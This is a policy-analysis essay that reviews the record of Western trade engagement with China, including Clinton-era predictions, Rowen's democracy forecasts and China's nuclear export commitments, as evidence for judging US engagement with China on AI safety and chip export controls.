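# What the record of trade with authoritarian states says about engaging AI rivals

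## What does it mean to bet on engagement with a rival?

Engagement is a policy of trading, talking or working with a rival state in the expectation that the contact will change that state's behavior. For about thirty years Western governments pursued it toward large authoritarian countries, above all China and Russia, and justified open trade partly by the hope that it would make those countries' politics freer. That hope is the trade-for-liberalization bet. It is a bet because the other state benefits from trade immediately, while the political change comes later, if at all, and nobody can enforce it. Some American policies toward China on artificial intelligence now rest on related reasoning, and the trade record is probably the fullest evidence of how well such reasoning holds up in practice.

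Germans call the idea *Wandel durch Handel*, "change through trade". It comes from a 1963 speech in which Egon Bahr, a West German Social Democrat, proposed changing the communist East through rapprochement. Later governments extended it to Russia. The American version took shape in June 1989, after Chinese troops killed protesters at Tiananmen Square. The journalist Bob Davis recounts in *What Happened to “Engagement” with China?* (2025) that President George H. W. Bush defended continued ties the next day by arguing that "the commercial contacts have led, in essence, to this quest for more freedom".

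### Engagement, liberalization and conditions

The former US officials O'Sullivan and Haass (2000), in *Engaging Problem Countries*, define engagement as the use of economic, political or cultural incentives to influence problem countries to change their behavior. The political scientist Dong Jung Kim, in *A Twenty Years' Crisis?*, describes economic engagement as policies that widen the other state's access to foreign markets, goods, technology, investment and know-how. Neither definition specifies which behavior should change or how. Davis, reviewing a history of the policy by the China scholar David Shambaugh, reports Shambaugh's view that this flexibility was the concept's genius. Engagement could mean anything from regular contact between American and Chinese counterparts to a more democratic China, so almost everyone could support some version of it. The same vagueness makes it harder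 to judge later whether the policy worked.

The remedy is to spell out a theory of change, the chain of causes by which a policy should produce its result. For the trade bet, the result is political liberalization, meaning movement toward civil liberties, the rule of law and competitive politics. The bet is largely the claim that market reform, or economic liberalization, leads to political liberalization.

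Engagement can be conditional, meaning that a benefit depends on specified conduct by the other state, or unconditional. O'Sullivan and Haass recommend that conditional engagement follow a "road map" listing each step and its reward, and they credit such a map with helping the United States normalize relations with Vietnam. Both sides have to keep to the map. The scheme loses its purpose if the target state finds it can reach the next stage without meeting the previous condition, and it collapses if Washington cannot deliver what it promised. Unconditional engagement offers benefits without an explicit expectation of anything in return. O'Sullivan and Haass think it suits cases where the aim is to strengthen civil society or private business, or where outsiders cannot tell who in the other government is able to keep a promise.

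President Bill Clinton threatened to withdraw China's normal trade relations (the ordinary US tariff treatment, formerly called most-favored-nation status) unless its human rights record improved, but he dropped that condition in 1994. From then on, any political change would have to come from the effects of trade itself, helped by diplomatic pressure that was no longer backed by the threat of higher tariffs.

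### From trade to freer politics, link by link

Clinton gave the fullest American statement of the causal chain in March 2000, when he was asking Congress to grant China permanent normal trade relations as the country prepared to join the World Trade Organization (WTO). His speech, *Remarks at the Paul H. Nitze School of Advanced International Studies* (2000), contains nearly every link.

The bet on engagement begins with trade raising incomes. Clinton observed that only about a third of the Chinese economy was then private and that 80 percent of business lending still went to state-owned firms. Opening the market would expose those firms to competition and bring in the foreign investment a modern economy needed.

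Higher incomes and open markets then create private firms and a middle class. Clinton put as much weight on the control the state would lose as on what citizens would gain. Under the old system, a typical worker lived in state housing and worked in a state factory that also ran the local school, clinic and shop. Someone who could lose their home, job and medical care all at once had strong reasons to keep quiet. As people moved to private employers, the government would have fewer ways to control them.

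The next step in the argument is that prosperity leads to political demands. Clinton predicted that people who can realize their ambitions in business "will demand a greater say". The reasoning is partly that property owners have more use for impartial courts than tenants of the state do, and partly that economic freedom changes people's habits. As a presidential candidate in 1999, George W. Bush said that economic freedom creates habits of liberty, and that those habits create expectations of democracy.

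In the last step, the state concedes. Clinton's example was Shenyang, an industrial city where people had lost their jobs and benefits when factories closed, and where a large protest had broken out. The local government responded by letting residents vote in some local elections, though the Communist Party still chose the candidates and decided who could vote. One party official explained that the authorities had to give ordinary people a voice if they wanted "to improve social control". Clinton expected the official to find that the process would not stop there. But the official's motive was control, and a ruling party can also respond to new demands by buying off the people making them or suppressing them. It will concede only where that looks better to its rulers than either alternative.

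A pattern in the data supported this chain. In 1996 the economist Henry Rowen observed that, excluding states that depended on oil, every country with a gross domestic product of at least $8,000 per head (in 1995 dollars adjusted for purchasing power) was rated at least "Partly Free" by the monitoring group Freedom House. He returned to the argument in a later essay, *When will the Chinese people be free?* An essay from the Hoover Institution cited the two cases that supporters found most encouraging. On a scale from zero to one hundred, South Korea's freedom rating rose from 33 in 1974 to 84 in 1995, and Taiwan, rated 25 in 1973, later held a free presidential election. Both had grown rich under authoritarian governments while trading heavily with the West.

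A correlation of this kind is evidence about how the start and end of the chain are related, but much weaker evidence about the steps between them. It cannot show whether the middle class caused the political change, or whether a party determined to stay in power would behave as the governments in Seoul and Taipei had. "Partly Free" is also a modest standard, well short of competitive democracy. Even someone who gave each of the four links an 80 percent chance of holding, assuming the earlier ones had held, should give the whole chain only about a 41 percent chance.

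American officials were more confident in some links than in others. In *The Failures of the ‘Failure of Engagement’ with China* (2019), the political scientist Alastair Iain Johnston separates two expectations in their statements. They generally expected Chinese society to liberalize, with more diverse interests and more demand for choice and responsive government. They were uncertain whether the government itself would liberalize, because that depended on the Communist Party's interests and would need continued outside pressure. Clinton's speech fits this reading at least in part. He said that WTO membership did not guarantee political reform and that change would need internal pressure and "external validation" of China's human rights struggle, but he also said that economic innovation and political empowerment would "inevitably go hand in hand".

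### Information, law and contact between elites

Besides rising incomes, supporters of trade described at least three other routes to a freer China, which could work even if the middle class turned out to be politically timid.

One argument for trade with China was that citizens who could read foreign news and talk to one another would be harder to govern by censorship. China had agreed to eliminate tariffs on information technology by 2005, which would make computers and phones cheaper, and Clinton noted that the number of Chinese internet addresses had gone from 2 million to 9 million in a year. As US trade representative, Charlene Barshefsky (2000) made the same case in *U.S. Trade Policy and the Trading System*, arguing that access to information would weaken the ability of hardliners to isolate the public from outside ideas.

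Trade was also expected to change China through legal commitments. WTO members accept rules and binding dispute settlement, so Clinton said an international body would review some of China's most important decisions for the first time. Supporters hoped that a government that had to publish its trade rules and defend them before a panel would get used to being constrained by law, and that its citizens would start to expect the same treatment at home. In its last national security strategy, the Clinton administration said it expected WTO entry to improve Chinese people's understanding of the rule of law (Neil Thomas, *Matters of Record*, 2019).

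Contact between elites is the least mechanical of the routes. Officials, officers, scientists and students who spend time with foreign counterparts may come home with different views, and some of them will later hold power. O'Sullivan and Haass recommend military training programs partly for this reason. It was long unclear how this effect was supposed to work. In *Social States*, Johnston tried to explain it by studying China's part in international security institutions from 1980 to 2000. He distinguishes mimicking, in which newcomers copy how others in a group behave; social influence, in which they conform for the sake of status; and persuasion, in which they change their minds. The three can look identical from the outside, so it may be hard to tell whether a diplomat who has learned the vocabulary of arms control believes any of it.

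Having several routes makes the bet less likely to fail, since one may work where another doesn't. But the routes are not independent, because informed citizens, new legal expectations and reform-minded officials all depend on leaders giving way, or at least not stopping them.

### Three aims that are easily confused

The aim discussed so far is to change a state's political system. Engagement can also aim to change how a state generally behaves abroad, such as whether it threatens its neighbors or works within international institutions, or to secure one specific commitment. The National Interest's *RIP* (2015) lists separately American policy's assumptions that political liberalization would follow growth and that integration would keep Beijing from forcibly challenging the international order. Either could be true without the other, since a dictatorship may be cautious abroad and a newly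 elected government may be belligerent.

Many practitioners of engagement say their concern was China's conduct abroad. Johnston quotes Chas Freeman, a diplomat who worked on China policy from the Nixon to the Clinton administrations, as saying that engagement was "almost entirely aimed at changing China's external behavior". In a 1997 speech that Thomas summarizes, Clinton named six American interests in engaging China, and changing its system of government was not among them. The six were a peaceful and prosperous world, stability in Asia, control of weapons of mass destruction, the fight against drugs and organized crime, open trade, and climate change.

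The theory of change also differs. Kim sets out the standard argument that trade makes states more peaceful. War with a trading partner means losing the trade, which makes aggression more expensive, and firms that depend on the partner lobby against conflict. Some scholars add that preferences also shift over a long period. None of these mechanisms requires the partner to hold elections. Kim argues that people who put the spread of democracy first should often oppose trade with an oppressive government, because the proceeds strengthen it, while people who rely on interdependence should favor it. Both groups are liberals in the usual sense of international relations theory, but they disagree when the partner is authoritarian.

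Engagement can also have the narrower aim of securing a specific commitment. In 1994 North Korea pledged to curtail its nuclear weapons development in exchange for fuel shipments, new power reactors and some diplomatic normalization. An agreement like that can succeed even if the government does not intend to reform, and outsiders can check compliance against a list of the agreed terms.

Mixing the aims of engagement can undermine it. O'Sullivan and Haass give the example of détente, when Richard Nixon and Henry Kissinger offered the Soviet Union favorable tariffs in return for strategic restraint. Congress then made the same tariffs depend also on how the Soviet government treated people at home, and the administration could not deliver them.

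Part of the confusion has a respectable source in Clinton's security strategies. As Thomas describes them, they treated security, prosperity and democracy as mutually supportive, with democracies more likely to cooperate on security and open economies more likely to pursue freedom. On that view, changing a state's political system is a way to change its conduct abroad, but that is a further causal claim that needs its own evidence.

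### Three ways of acting on a state

Whatever its aim, contact can work by changing what the other state gains or loses by its behavior, what it knows, or what it wants.

The most familiar way to influence a government through engagement is to change what it stands to gain or lose. In *The Logic of Positive Engagement*, the political scientist Miroslav Nincic (2006) calls rewards of this type "trading carrots". They give a government an incentive to act differently without trying to change its motives. To work, the reward must outweigh what the government gives up by making the concession, including any support it loses at home, and each side must believe that the other can deliver. Nincic cites evidence that goods the recipient uses up remain effective inducements because it keeps needing more, while capital goods that let it reproduce the seller's industry have the least long-term effect.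 Trade can also influence a state without an explicit bargain, by giving it more to lose.

A state may also change its policy because it has learned something, even if its goals stay the same. Joseph Nye's *Nuclear learning and U.S.–Soviet security regimes* (1987) applied the idea of learning to the two superpowers' dealings over nuclear weapons. Two governments that remain enemies can both learn that a practice makes accidental war more likely, and each then has its own reason to give it up, without needing an inducement from the other. But knowledge is hard to take back once shared, and the recipient decides how to use it.

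Changing what a state wants is the most ambitious of the three. Nincic calls incentives that aim to do this "catalytic carrots", and he argues that they work through domestic politics. Isolation enriches smugglers and protected producers, who then support the government that keeps the country isolated, and it lets that government brand its critics as agents of a hostile power. Opening the economy strengthens people who need good relations with the outside world. If the government comes to depend on them, its own interests shift, and outsiders need fewer rewards or threats to influence it. Nincic expects this mainly where a government's old base of support is already weakening, which is arguably not the case for a secure government. Persuasion among elites, of the type Johnston studied, can also change what a state wants.

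In *Strategic Uses of Economic Interdependence*, Kahler and Kastner (2006) similarly divide economic policies into three kinds: those that link trade directly to changed behavior, those that use interdependence as a constraint, and those meant to transform the other state's foreign policy goals. From cases involving South Korea, Taiwan and mainland China, they found preliminary support for the view that direct linkage works less well when the state attempting it is a democracy, and that transformation works better when the target is one. Three cases are few, but the finding suggests that the approaches need different conditions and that evidence for one does not automatically apply to another.

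The distinction also affects how long a change is likely to last. A state that changes its behavior for a reward may change back when the reward ends. If it changes because it has learned something or wants different things, the new behavior could outlast the policy that produced it, but this is harder to verify because outsiders can see what the state does and have to guess why.

### The three AI policies

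Three American policies toward China on AI involve engagement in this sense, and none of them is aimed at liberalization. The first is AI safety talks, either between governments (track 1) or between experts without government authority (track 2). These are meant to build a common understanding of the dangers and to reach specific agreements, such as an incident channel through which each government would warn the other of a serious AI accident. The second is joint safety research, which is meant to make Chinese AI systems safer by producing methods that Chinese developers will adopt. The third is relaxing export controls, the rules that ban the sale of listed goods or require a license for it. The goods at issue here are mainly AI chips and the machines that make them. Davis notes that by September 2025 the second Trump administration had eased some of the chip controls it inherited. As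 a form of engagement, easing controls is meant to keep Chinese developers dependent on American chips, so that the United States retains influence over what they build.

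## What did supporters of trade with China predict, and what happened?

For about two decades, American leaders publicly made the political case for trade with China. They predicted which way China would change but almost never when. At a press conference the day after the Tiananmen killings, President George H. W. Bush credited the protests to commerce. He also said more generally that as people gain a commercial incentive, in China or in other totalitarian systems, "the move to democracy becomes more inexorable" (transcript published by the USC US-China Institute).

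People still quote a prediction from Clinton's speech of March 2000. Beijing had been trying to crack down on the internet, and Clinton wished it luck: "That's sort of like trying to nail Jell-O to the wall." He expected the number of Chinese internet addresses to pass 20 million that year, and he asked his audience to imagine how much the internet could change China, given that it had already changed an open society like America. He argued that Beijing's effort to control the internet proved how real the changes were and was a reason to bring China into the world faster. By that reasoning, nothing Beijing did about the internet could count against the prediction, because both tolerance and repression would confirm it.

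In 2005 Robert Zoellick, the deputy secretary of state, called on China to become a "responsible stakeholder" in the American-led international order. Davis notes that many in Beijing found the phrase paternalistic and insulting. Most of Zoellick's speech was about China's conduct abroad, but he also said that closed politics could not be a permanent feature of Chinese society, because better-off citizens would want more say in their future. George W. Bush made the same argument in August 2008, while in Beijing for the Olympics. In a radio address reported by Fox News, he said that young people who grow up with freedom in one part of their lives "will ultimately demand freedom in other areas".

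This prediction suited the exporters who made it to Congress, but some of the people with the most at stake shared it. Clinton read from a letter in which Martin Lee, the leader of Hong Kong's Democratic Party, called the WTO agreement the best long-term hope for China to become a member in good standing of the international community. Lee feared that hopes of political and legal reform would recede if Congress refused. Clinton also quoted Ren Wanding, who welcomed the deal as a possible new beginning. The Chinese government had jailed Ren twice, the first time for founding a human rights league.

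### Prediction or promise?

The argument over what Washington had promised became heated in 2018, when Kurt Campbell and Ely Ratner, two former Obama administration officials, published *The China Reckoning* in Foreign Affairs. Davis quotes their conclusion: "Diplomatic and commercial engagement have not brought political and economic openness." They argued that American policy had rested on the mistaken expectation that it would.

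The journalist James Mann had said much the same eleven years earlier. In the Los Angeles Times essay *The three futures of China* (2007), he called the belief in inevitable change the "Soothing Scenario". He wrote that it had helped one constituency after another, beginning with the national security officials who wanted China as a partner against the Soviet Union. Mann thought Americans were neglecting the possibility that China would grow rich while its political system stayed roughly the same. In *Getting China Wrong* (2022), the political scientist Aaron Friedberg, who had worked for Vice President Dick Cheney, similarly treats engagement as a gamble on China's transformation. He thinks it failed because Western governments underestimated how resourceful and ruthless the Communist Party would be in defending its rule.

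Johnston and Thomas dispute the premise because they read the official record as concerned mainly with China's conduct abroad, including its arms control commitments. Joseph Nye, who worked on Asia policy at the Pentagon under Clinton, describes the strategy as integrating China while hedging. The United States opened trade with China but also reaffirmed its alliance with Japan in case China's rise went badly.

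Plenty of evidence supports the defenders. In *President Clinton March 1 Remarks on China WTO/NTR Debate* (2000), Clinton asked whether Americans knew what China would be like in 20 years and answered, "Of course we don't." A month later, in San Jose, he said the aim was to find the most intelligent way to "increase the chances" of a more open and democratic China. In *Assistant Secretary of State Roth May 9 Speech on China* (2000), Stanley Roth, the State Department's senior official for East Asia, described the objective as "a strong, stable, prosperous and open China", a phrase that omits democracy. The historical record also suggests that liberalization was not the elder Bush's main motive. After reading declassified papers from 1989, Shambaugh concluded in *The Other Tiananmen Papers* that Bush wanted above all to preserve the relationship and cared less about penalizing Beijing.

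Both sides can quote the same people accurately because those people spoke cautiously when they described what policy could achieve and very confidently when they needed votes or public patience. It seems that American leaders predicted liberalization without guaranteeing it, and that several of them treated it as a secondary aim. But a secondary aim can still fail, and these leaders used the prediction to win support for permanent trade ties.

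Clinton believed that WTO membership would move China "faster and further in the right direction", and he was certain it would do so more than rejection would. Readers can check the first claim against China's later history, but that history alone cannot settle the second, which also depends on how China would have developed if Congress had voted no.

### Henry Rowen's forecasts

Rowen was one of the few supporters who gave dates and said how to measure his prediction. His 1996 article predicted that China would become a democracy around 2015. He offered a more modest claim for testing, that Freedom House would rate China at least Partly Free by that year. In the shorter version that the Hoover Institution published, he wrote that China's rating in 2015 would probably be near Taiwan's in 1984, which was 33 on a scale of zero to one hundred, and "on the verge of becoming much higher". The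 National Bureau of Asian Research's *Realism or Evangelism?* records that Freedom House still gave China its worst possible score in January 1996.

Because of this forecast, Rowen advised Washington to make China's trade status permanent and to stop using trade as leverage in other disputes. In his words, "Washington bets that a rich China will become democratic".

He then revised the date twice. In *The Growth of Freedoms in China* (2001), he recalculated China's likely income and moved the date to 2020. He acknowledged that it might seem to be slipping by a year every year, but attributed the change to corrected figures, not events in China. By 2007 he had returned to 2015 and added a bolder forecast. If growth and education kept up their recent pace, he wrote in an essay reprinted as *China is Moving Towards Democracy* (2010), China would by 2025 be "correctly classed as belonging to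 the Free nations of the earth".

| Forecast made | Predicted Freedom House status | Deadline | Actual status |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1996 | At least Partly Free | 2015 | Not Free |
| 2001 | At least Partly Free | 2020 | Not Free |
| 2007 | Partly Free | 2015 | Not Free |
| 2007 | Free | 2025 | Not Free |

None of the forecasts came close. Freedom House's *Freedom in the World 2026* (2026), which covers 2025, gives China 9 points out of 100. China scores minus 2 out of 40 for political rights. It gets zero on every question about elections, parties and who makes policy, and one point for its measures against corruption. Freedom House subtracts three points because the authorities are deliberately altering the population of minority regions such as Xinjiang and Tibet. Rowen's predicted 33 is not directly comparable with the 9, because he converted an older seven-point rating to a hundred-point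 scale and Freedom House now adds up 25 separate indicators. But on his scale China stood at 7 in 1998, so he expected a large rise, and it did not happen.

A second measure supports the same conclusion. The V-Dem Institute's *Democracy Report 2026* (2026) combines the judgments of country experts into an index of liberal democracy that runs from zero to one. China scores 0.04 for 2025 and ranks 171st of 179 countries and territories. Taiwan and South Korea, the two cases that encouraged Rowen most, score 0.70 and 0.74. Both organizations rely on expert judgment and could share a bias, but China has no competitive national elections, so it is hard to imagine a bias large enough to make the forecast correct.

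Rowen's supporters cannot blame the economy either, because his forecasts depended on growth and schooling, and China achieved both. He had projected an income of about $7,000 a head by 2015 in the first version and $10,000 in the last. On the World Bank's purchasing-power figures, China passed his original threshold of $8,000 in 1995 dollars during the 2010s and kept growing. He had expected more than a hundred million people to hold higher degrees by 2020, and that year's census counted about 218 million with at least some college education. Since the predicted result did not follow even though these conditions were met, the forecast's failure is much clearer than that of most political forecasts.

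### Why the income pattern misled

The correlation behind Rowen's forecasts was strong. It covered all thirty-one countries he counted as rich in 1998, and it still held in 2005, when Singapore was the only rich country not rated Free, according to a Chicago Tribune column that China Digital Times excerpted.

But part of the research Rowen relied on was about how long democracies last once they exist. He cited Adam Przeworski and co-authors for the finding that democracy becomes "impregnable" at an income of about $8,000. If countries became democratic for all sorts of reasons and only the rich ones stayed democratic, this would produce the correlation Rowen saw, but that correlation would give no reason to expect a rich dictatorship to fall.

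In the 2007 essay, Rowen also cited another explanation, from Daron Acemoglu and co-authors, who found "no evidence of a causal effect" of income on democracy. They thought that events deep in a country's history had set it on a path that shaped both its politics and its wealth. Rowen reported this view fairly but kept his forecast. He preferred the work of the economist Robert Barro, who had found that higher incomes and more primary schooling predict more freedom, with a lag of about two decades. The lag helped Rowen explain why China was less free in 2007 than its income implied. A defender could now use the lag again to move the date to the late 2030s, but if the date can always be moved, the forecast can't be proved wrong.

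Political systems also change less often than the income pattern suggests. Freedom House reports that 71 percent of the countries it rated Not Free in 2005 were still Not Free twenty years later. Of the countries it rated Partly Free in 2005, nine have since become Free and nineteen have become Not Free. Mann's 2007 forecast that China's politics might not change has proved much more accurate than Rowen's.

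### The economy opened and politics did not

China's economy did liberalize, at least for a time. Davis recounts that China privatized state firms and cut tariffs and subsidies to win American support for its WTO bid. In 2000, Clinton put the private share of the economy at about a third. In 2018, Xi Jinping, the Party's general secretary, credited private firms with more than 60 percent of output and 80 percent of urban jobs. The two figures may not define "private" in the same way, but the private share clearly grew. Attitudes changed too. Rowen cited a 2005 survey of twenty countries in which 74 percent of Chinese respondents called the free market the best economic system, the highest share in any country surveyed.

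Even as China opened its economy, the state kept control of the large banks and of industries it considered strategic. Under Xi, the Party has tightened its control over private companies. Campbell and Ratner's claim that engagement brought no economic openness therefore seems too strong for the decade around WTO entry, but more accurate for the years since.

Rowen had named several early signs of political change, and they make a better test than the overall score because they show where the change stopped. One was village elections. In 1996 he reported that villagers had elected 90 percent of village committees by the early 1990s, and he expected electoral competition to spread to higher levels of government, as it had in Taiwan. Villages still hold elections. But Freedom House reports that intimidation, harassment, fraud and sometimes detention often keep independent candidates off the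 ballot or out of office, and officials above the lowest levels still depend on the Party for their posts.

China had about 3,000 lawyers when economic reform began and 110,000 by 1997, and it now has more than 600,000. Rowen thought the growing demand for law would in time restrain the state, although he noted that the ordinary courts had no jurisdiction over the Party and that a 1995 report put the conviction rate at 99.7 percent. Courts still convict almost everyone prosecutors bring to trial. More lawyers and statutes have made commerce more predictable but have not given judges any independence from the Party, which suggests that the number of lawyers was a poor indicator of whether law would restrain the state.

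Rowen was most confident, and most wrong, about the media. He wrote in 1996 that freedom of information was "rising inexorably", and that China had not prosecuted a journalist for several years, apart from some reporters accused of selling state secrets. Freedom House, citing a count by the Committee to Protect Journalists, reports that China held at least 50 journalists in prison by December 2025. In 2024 one of them, Zhang Zhan, finished a four-year sentence for her reporting, and in September 2025 she received another four years. Censors block thousands of websites, and in July 2025 the police ministry launched a pilot system that gives internet users a single verified identity across platforms.

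Even some changes that had looked settled were reversed. In 2016, a scholar quoted in Gilley (2019) wrote that the two-term limit for top leaders had become "highly institutionalized". China's legislature removed the limit on the presidency in 2018 and unanimously gave Xi a third term in 2023. Hong Kong, which Freedom House scores separately, has lost 26 points in twenty years. In 2021, a Hong Kong court convicted Martin Lee, whose letter Clinton had read aloud, of taking part in an unauthorized protest.

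Scores of this kind measure political rights and civil liberties, and they give little weight to some important changes in daily life. Most Chinese people can now choose their jobs, homes and spouses with much less official interference than their parents could. Clinton was right that the state would stop being everyone's employer and landlord, but wrong to think that it would then lack the means to control people.

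### Testing the links one at a time

National scores show that trade did not lead to freer politics in China as supporters predicted, but they don't show which step in the expected process failed. Several studies within China have examined individual steps, and their results suggest that more than one was weak.

#### Entrepreneurs

The predicted chain of events depended on business owners wanting political change, or at least courts and officials that the Party did not control. For *Allies of the State* (2010), the political scientists Jie Chen and Bruce Dickson surveyed about two thousand private entrepreneurs in five provinces on the coast, where trade had created the most private wealth. The owners mostly supported the existing system, and those with close ties to the Party tended to be less favorable to multiparty democracy. To build this support, the Party's leader, Jiang Zemin, had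 opened membership to private business owners in 2001, giving them access to officials, credit and a degree of protection. Rowen had taken the enrollment of capitalists as a sign that the Party was giving up its ideology, but it can equally be seen as a way to win over potential opponents.

Kellee Tsai reached a compatible conclusion in *Capitalism without Democracy* (2007), based on a national survey and several hundred interviews. She found that entrepreneurs did not form a class with shared political interests. They worked around obstructive rules with help from local officials, for instance by registering a private company as a collective one. These workarounds sometimes led Beijing to change the formal rules, so business owners influenced policy without demanding elections.

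Surveys under an authoritarian government probably overstate loyalty. Erin Baggott Carter, Brett Carter and Stephen Schick (2024) tested this with list experiments, in which respondents say how many statements on a list they agree with, but not which ones. Support for the Party was above 90 percent when the researchers asked directly and between 50 and 70 percent when they used lists. Entrepreneurs may also be hiding discontent, but people who hide their views from a pollster are unlikely to press them on the government.

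#### Students and the uncensored internet

Yuyu Chen and David Yang ran the most direct test of Clinton's claim about the internet. In *The Impact of Media Censorship* (2019), they followed about 1,800 university students in Beijing for 18 months. They gave some students free access to software that gets around the censors and left others without it for comparison. Nearly half of the students offered the software did not use it. Among those who did, almost none spent time on foreign news sites.

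In another part of the experiment, the researchers spent a few months sending some students newsletters and quizzes that rewarded them for finding reports in foreign media. These students began to read foreign news and kept reading it after the rewards stopped. They became better informed about censored events, more pessimistic about the Chinese economy and more critical of the government. Some paid to renew the software when their free access ended. The students passed on only a little of what they had learned to their roommates.

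So information did change minds once people looked at it, much as Clinton had expected, but there was little demand for it. Chen and Yang calculated from their results that Chinese censorship could survive even if many people had access to the open internet, because few would seek out political news and those few would not spread it far. The censors only had to make foreign news inconvenient enough that most people never got into the habit of reading it. The students came from elite universities in one city, so the numbers may not hold for the whole country, but they were young, educated and well placed to be curious, and the theory predicted the strongest effect among people like them.

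#### Unrest and the official response

The last link is how rulers respond when people make demands. Filipe Campante, Davin Chor and Bingjing Li studied it in *The Political Economy Consequences of China's Export Slowdown* (2023). World trade slowed between 2013 and 2015, which hit some Chinese prefectures (administrative areas below the province) harder than others because prefectures made different goods for different markets. The researchers used those differences to separate the effect of falling exports from other local conditions.

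Prefectures whose exports fell more sharply had more strikes. Their governments emphasized stability more in their annual work reports and spent more on public security and social programs. Beijing was more likely to replace local Party secretaries whose prefectures had more strikes than the slowdown alone would explain. That gave officials more reason to buy off or police protesters than to experiment with elections. Clinton had hoped that the Shenyang officials who let residents vote after a protest were at the beginning of a process. Fifteen years later, local governments typically responded to protests with a combination of money and policing.

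The study also gives some reason to doubt the bet on trade. Unrest rose when trade fell, which suggests that export growth had been keeping workers quiet. Prosperity could still raise expectations over a generation, but the short-run calm gives the Party time.

Technology has made it easier for governments to respond to unrest with repression. In *AI-tocracy* (2023), Martin Beraja, Andrew Kao, David Yang and Noam Yuchtman matched more than nine thousand episodes of unrest with almost three million government purchasing contracts. Local governments bought more facial-recognition systems in the months after unrest in their area. These purchases seem to have reduced later unrest. Protests are more common in good weather, so the researchers used weather to test this, and found that good weather led to less unrest in places that had already bought more of the technology. Companies that won these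 contracts later developed more new software for both government and commercial customers, and became more likely to export.

In this industry at least, demand from the police helped Chinese firms innovate, which in turn gave the police better tools. That finding runs counter to one of the arguments for trade, Clinton's expectation that a knowledge economy would need political freedom.

### The Party's defense against "peaceful evolution"

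The Chinese leadership knew what Western governments hoped trade would do. In the 1950s John Foster Dulles, the American secretary of state, spoke of the "peaceful evolution" of communist systems. Davis notes that when relations resumed in the 1970s, Chinese officials remembered the phrase as a plan to undermine their rule. In November 1989, a few months after Tiananmen and as communist governments collapsed across Eastern Europe, Deng Xiaoping told a foreign visitor that the West was fighting a war without gunsmoke to bring socialist countries over to capitalism. He kept opening the economy anyway, betting that the Party could take the investment and technology while blocking the political effects Washington hoped for.

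The clearest statement of this policy is Document No. 9, an internal circular that the Party's General Office distributed in April 2013, soon after Xi took power. In it, the Party warned officials about seven ideas, including constitutional democracy, universal values, civil society, an independent press and unrestrained free markets, and described their spread as a threat to its rule. It also accused Western embassies, media and nongovernmental organizations of cultivating hostile forces inside China, and told officials to tighten their control over the media and the internet. Gilley describes a ban from the same year on mentioning seven "dangerous" subjects, which largely overlap with these ideas but also include judicial independence and the Party's own past blunders. In 2015 a Beijing court sentenced Gao Yu, a journalist in her seventies, to seven years in prison for leaking the circular.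 A higher court later cut her sentence to five years.

Several ideas on the list match the ways supporters expected trade to work. The Party then acted against most of them. In 2015 police detained or questioned about three hundred rights lawyers and their associates. A law that took effect in 2017 put foreign nongovernmental organizations under police supervision, and the number registered in China fell from more than 7,000 in 2016 to fewer than 400 in 2018, according to figures Davis cites from Shambaugh. Some of that drop may reflect a change in what counted as registration, but many groups did leave or close their programs.

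Robert Gates, a former head of both the CIA and the Pentagon, thinks the repression shows that engagement was working. He told Davis that trade was creating centers of power outside the Party, such as the entrepreneur Jack Ma, and that "Xi felt like the Party was losing control". On this view, the early links held well enough to alarm China's leaders, who then deliberately broke the last one. This fits the timing of Document No. 9, and some Chinese officials did regard engagement as a trap. But the view is hard to test because it counts a crackdown as a sign of success, as Clinton had done with the crackdown on the internet.

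Even if Gates is right, the bet had a flaw that better luck would not have fixed. It could succeed only if the Party's leaders failed to foresee the political change that trade was expected to bring, or accepted it, but American presidents had been describing that change in public since 1989.

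## Did engagement change China's conduct on specific issues?

American governments also asked China for much smaller changes than democracy, such as ending nuclear sales to one country or closing the factories that made one chemical. These requests resemble AI safety talks more than the trade-for-liberalization bet does, because a government can grant them without loosening its hold on power. China agreed to a fair number of them. It kept some promises for many years, others for a year or two, and others hardly at all.

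### Nuclear exports

China at first opposed the whole idea of nonproliferation. Evan Medeiros's *Integrating a Rising Power into Global Nonproliferation Regimes* (2002) quotes a Chinese government statement from 1963, the year before the country's first nuclear test, that peace would be safer if a larger number of socialist countries had the bomb. In 1968 China refused to sign the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), under which states without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them and states with nuclear weapons promise not to help them do so. In the early 1980s Chinese firms were still selling nuclear equipment to Latin America, Africa and South Asia without safeguards, the inspections that check whether a buyer uses it for peaceful purposes. China also gave extensive direct help to Pakistan's nuclear weapons program.

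Twenty years later China belonged to the NPT and most other major nonproliferation agreements, and its few remaining nuclear exports were under safeguards. Medeiros, a political scientist who later advised President Obama on Asia, gives American diplomacy much of the credit in his doctoral thesis and his book *Reluctant Restraint*.

Medeiros divides the bargaining into three rounds. In the first, from 1981 to 1985, the United States offered a civilian nuclear cooperation agreement that would give China access to American reactor technology. During those talks China adopted its first basic export rules and joined the International Atomic Energy Agency, which carries out safeguards inspections. In the second, from 1990 to 1996, Washington mostly threatened sanctions over Chinese nuclear dealings with Algeria, Iran and Pakistan. China narrowed some exports and promised in May 1996 to stop helping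 facilities that were not under safeguards, but he judges that the threats had limited effect.

After that, Washington went back to offering rewards. The Clinton administration offered to activate the 1985 nuclear cooperation agreement, which had never taken effect. In return, China issued public export controls, joined a committee of nuclear suppliers, and in 1997 pledged to end its nuclear cooperation with Iran. Medeiros attributes these decisions mainly to Chinese leaders' hopes of better relations with Washington.

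The Iran pledge is the clearest case of American influence, because the NPT did not require it. As a member of the treaty, Iran could legally buy civilian nuclear technology under inspection. Medeiros concludes that China would probably not have given up this trade if Washington had not intervened. But by the time China dropped its plan to build Iran a uranium conversion plant, Iran already had the Chinese designs, and it built the plant itself.

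### Pressure or socialization

Medeiros credits American policy with no influence on the most famous step, China's accession to the NPT in 1992. Joining required little of China, since the treaty recognized it as a nuclear-weapon state and let it keep its arsenal. France had also announced in 1991 that it would join, which would have left China as the only one of the five recognized nuclear powers outside the treaty.

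China had more to lose from the test ban. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty forbids all nuclear explosions. China had carried out about 45 tests and the United States more than a thousand, so a ban would freeze Chinese weapons at a less advanced stage. China held its last announced test in July 1996 and signed the treaty that September. Johnston argues in *Social States* that rewards and threats cannot explain the signature, because nobody was offering China a material reward for it. He attributes it to social influence, arguing that Chinese diplomats did not want their country to be the one that wrecked a treaty most of the world supported. A global network of seismic stations now monitors for explosions, so a large test would be hard to hide. Nearly thirty years after signing, neither China nor the United States had ratified the treaty.

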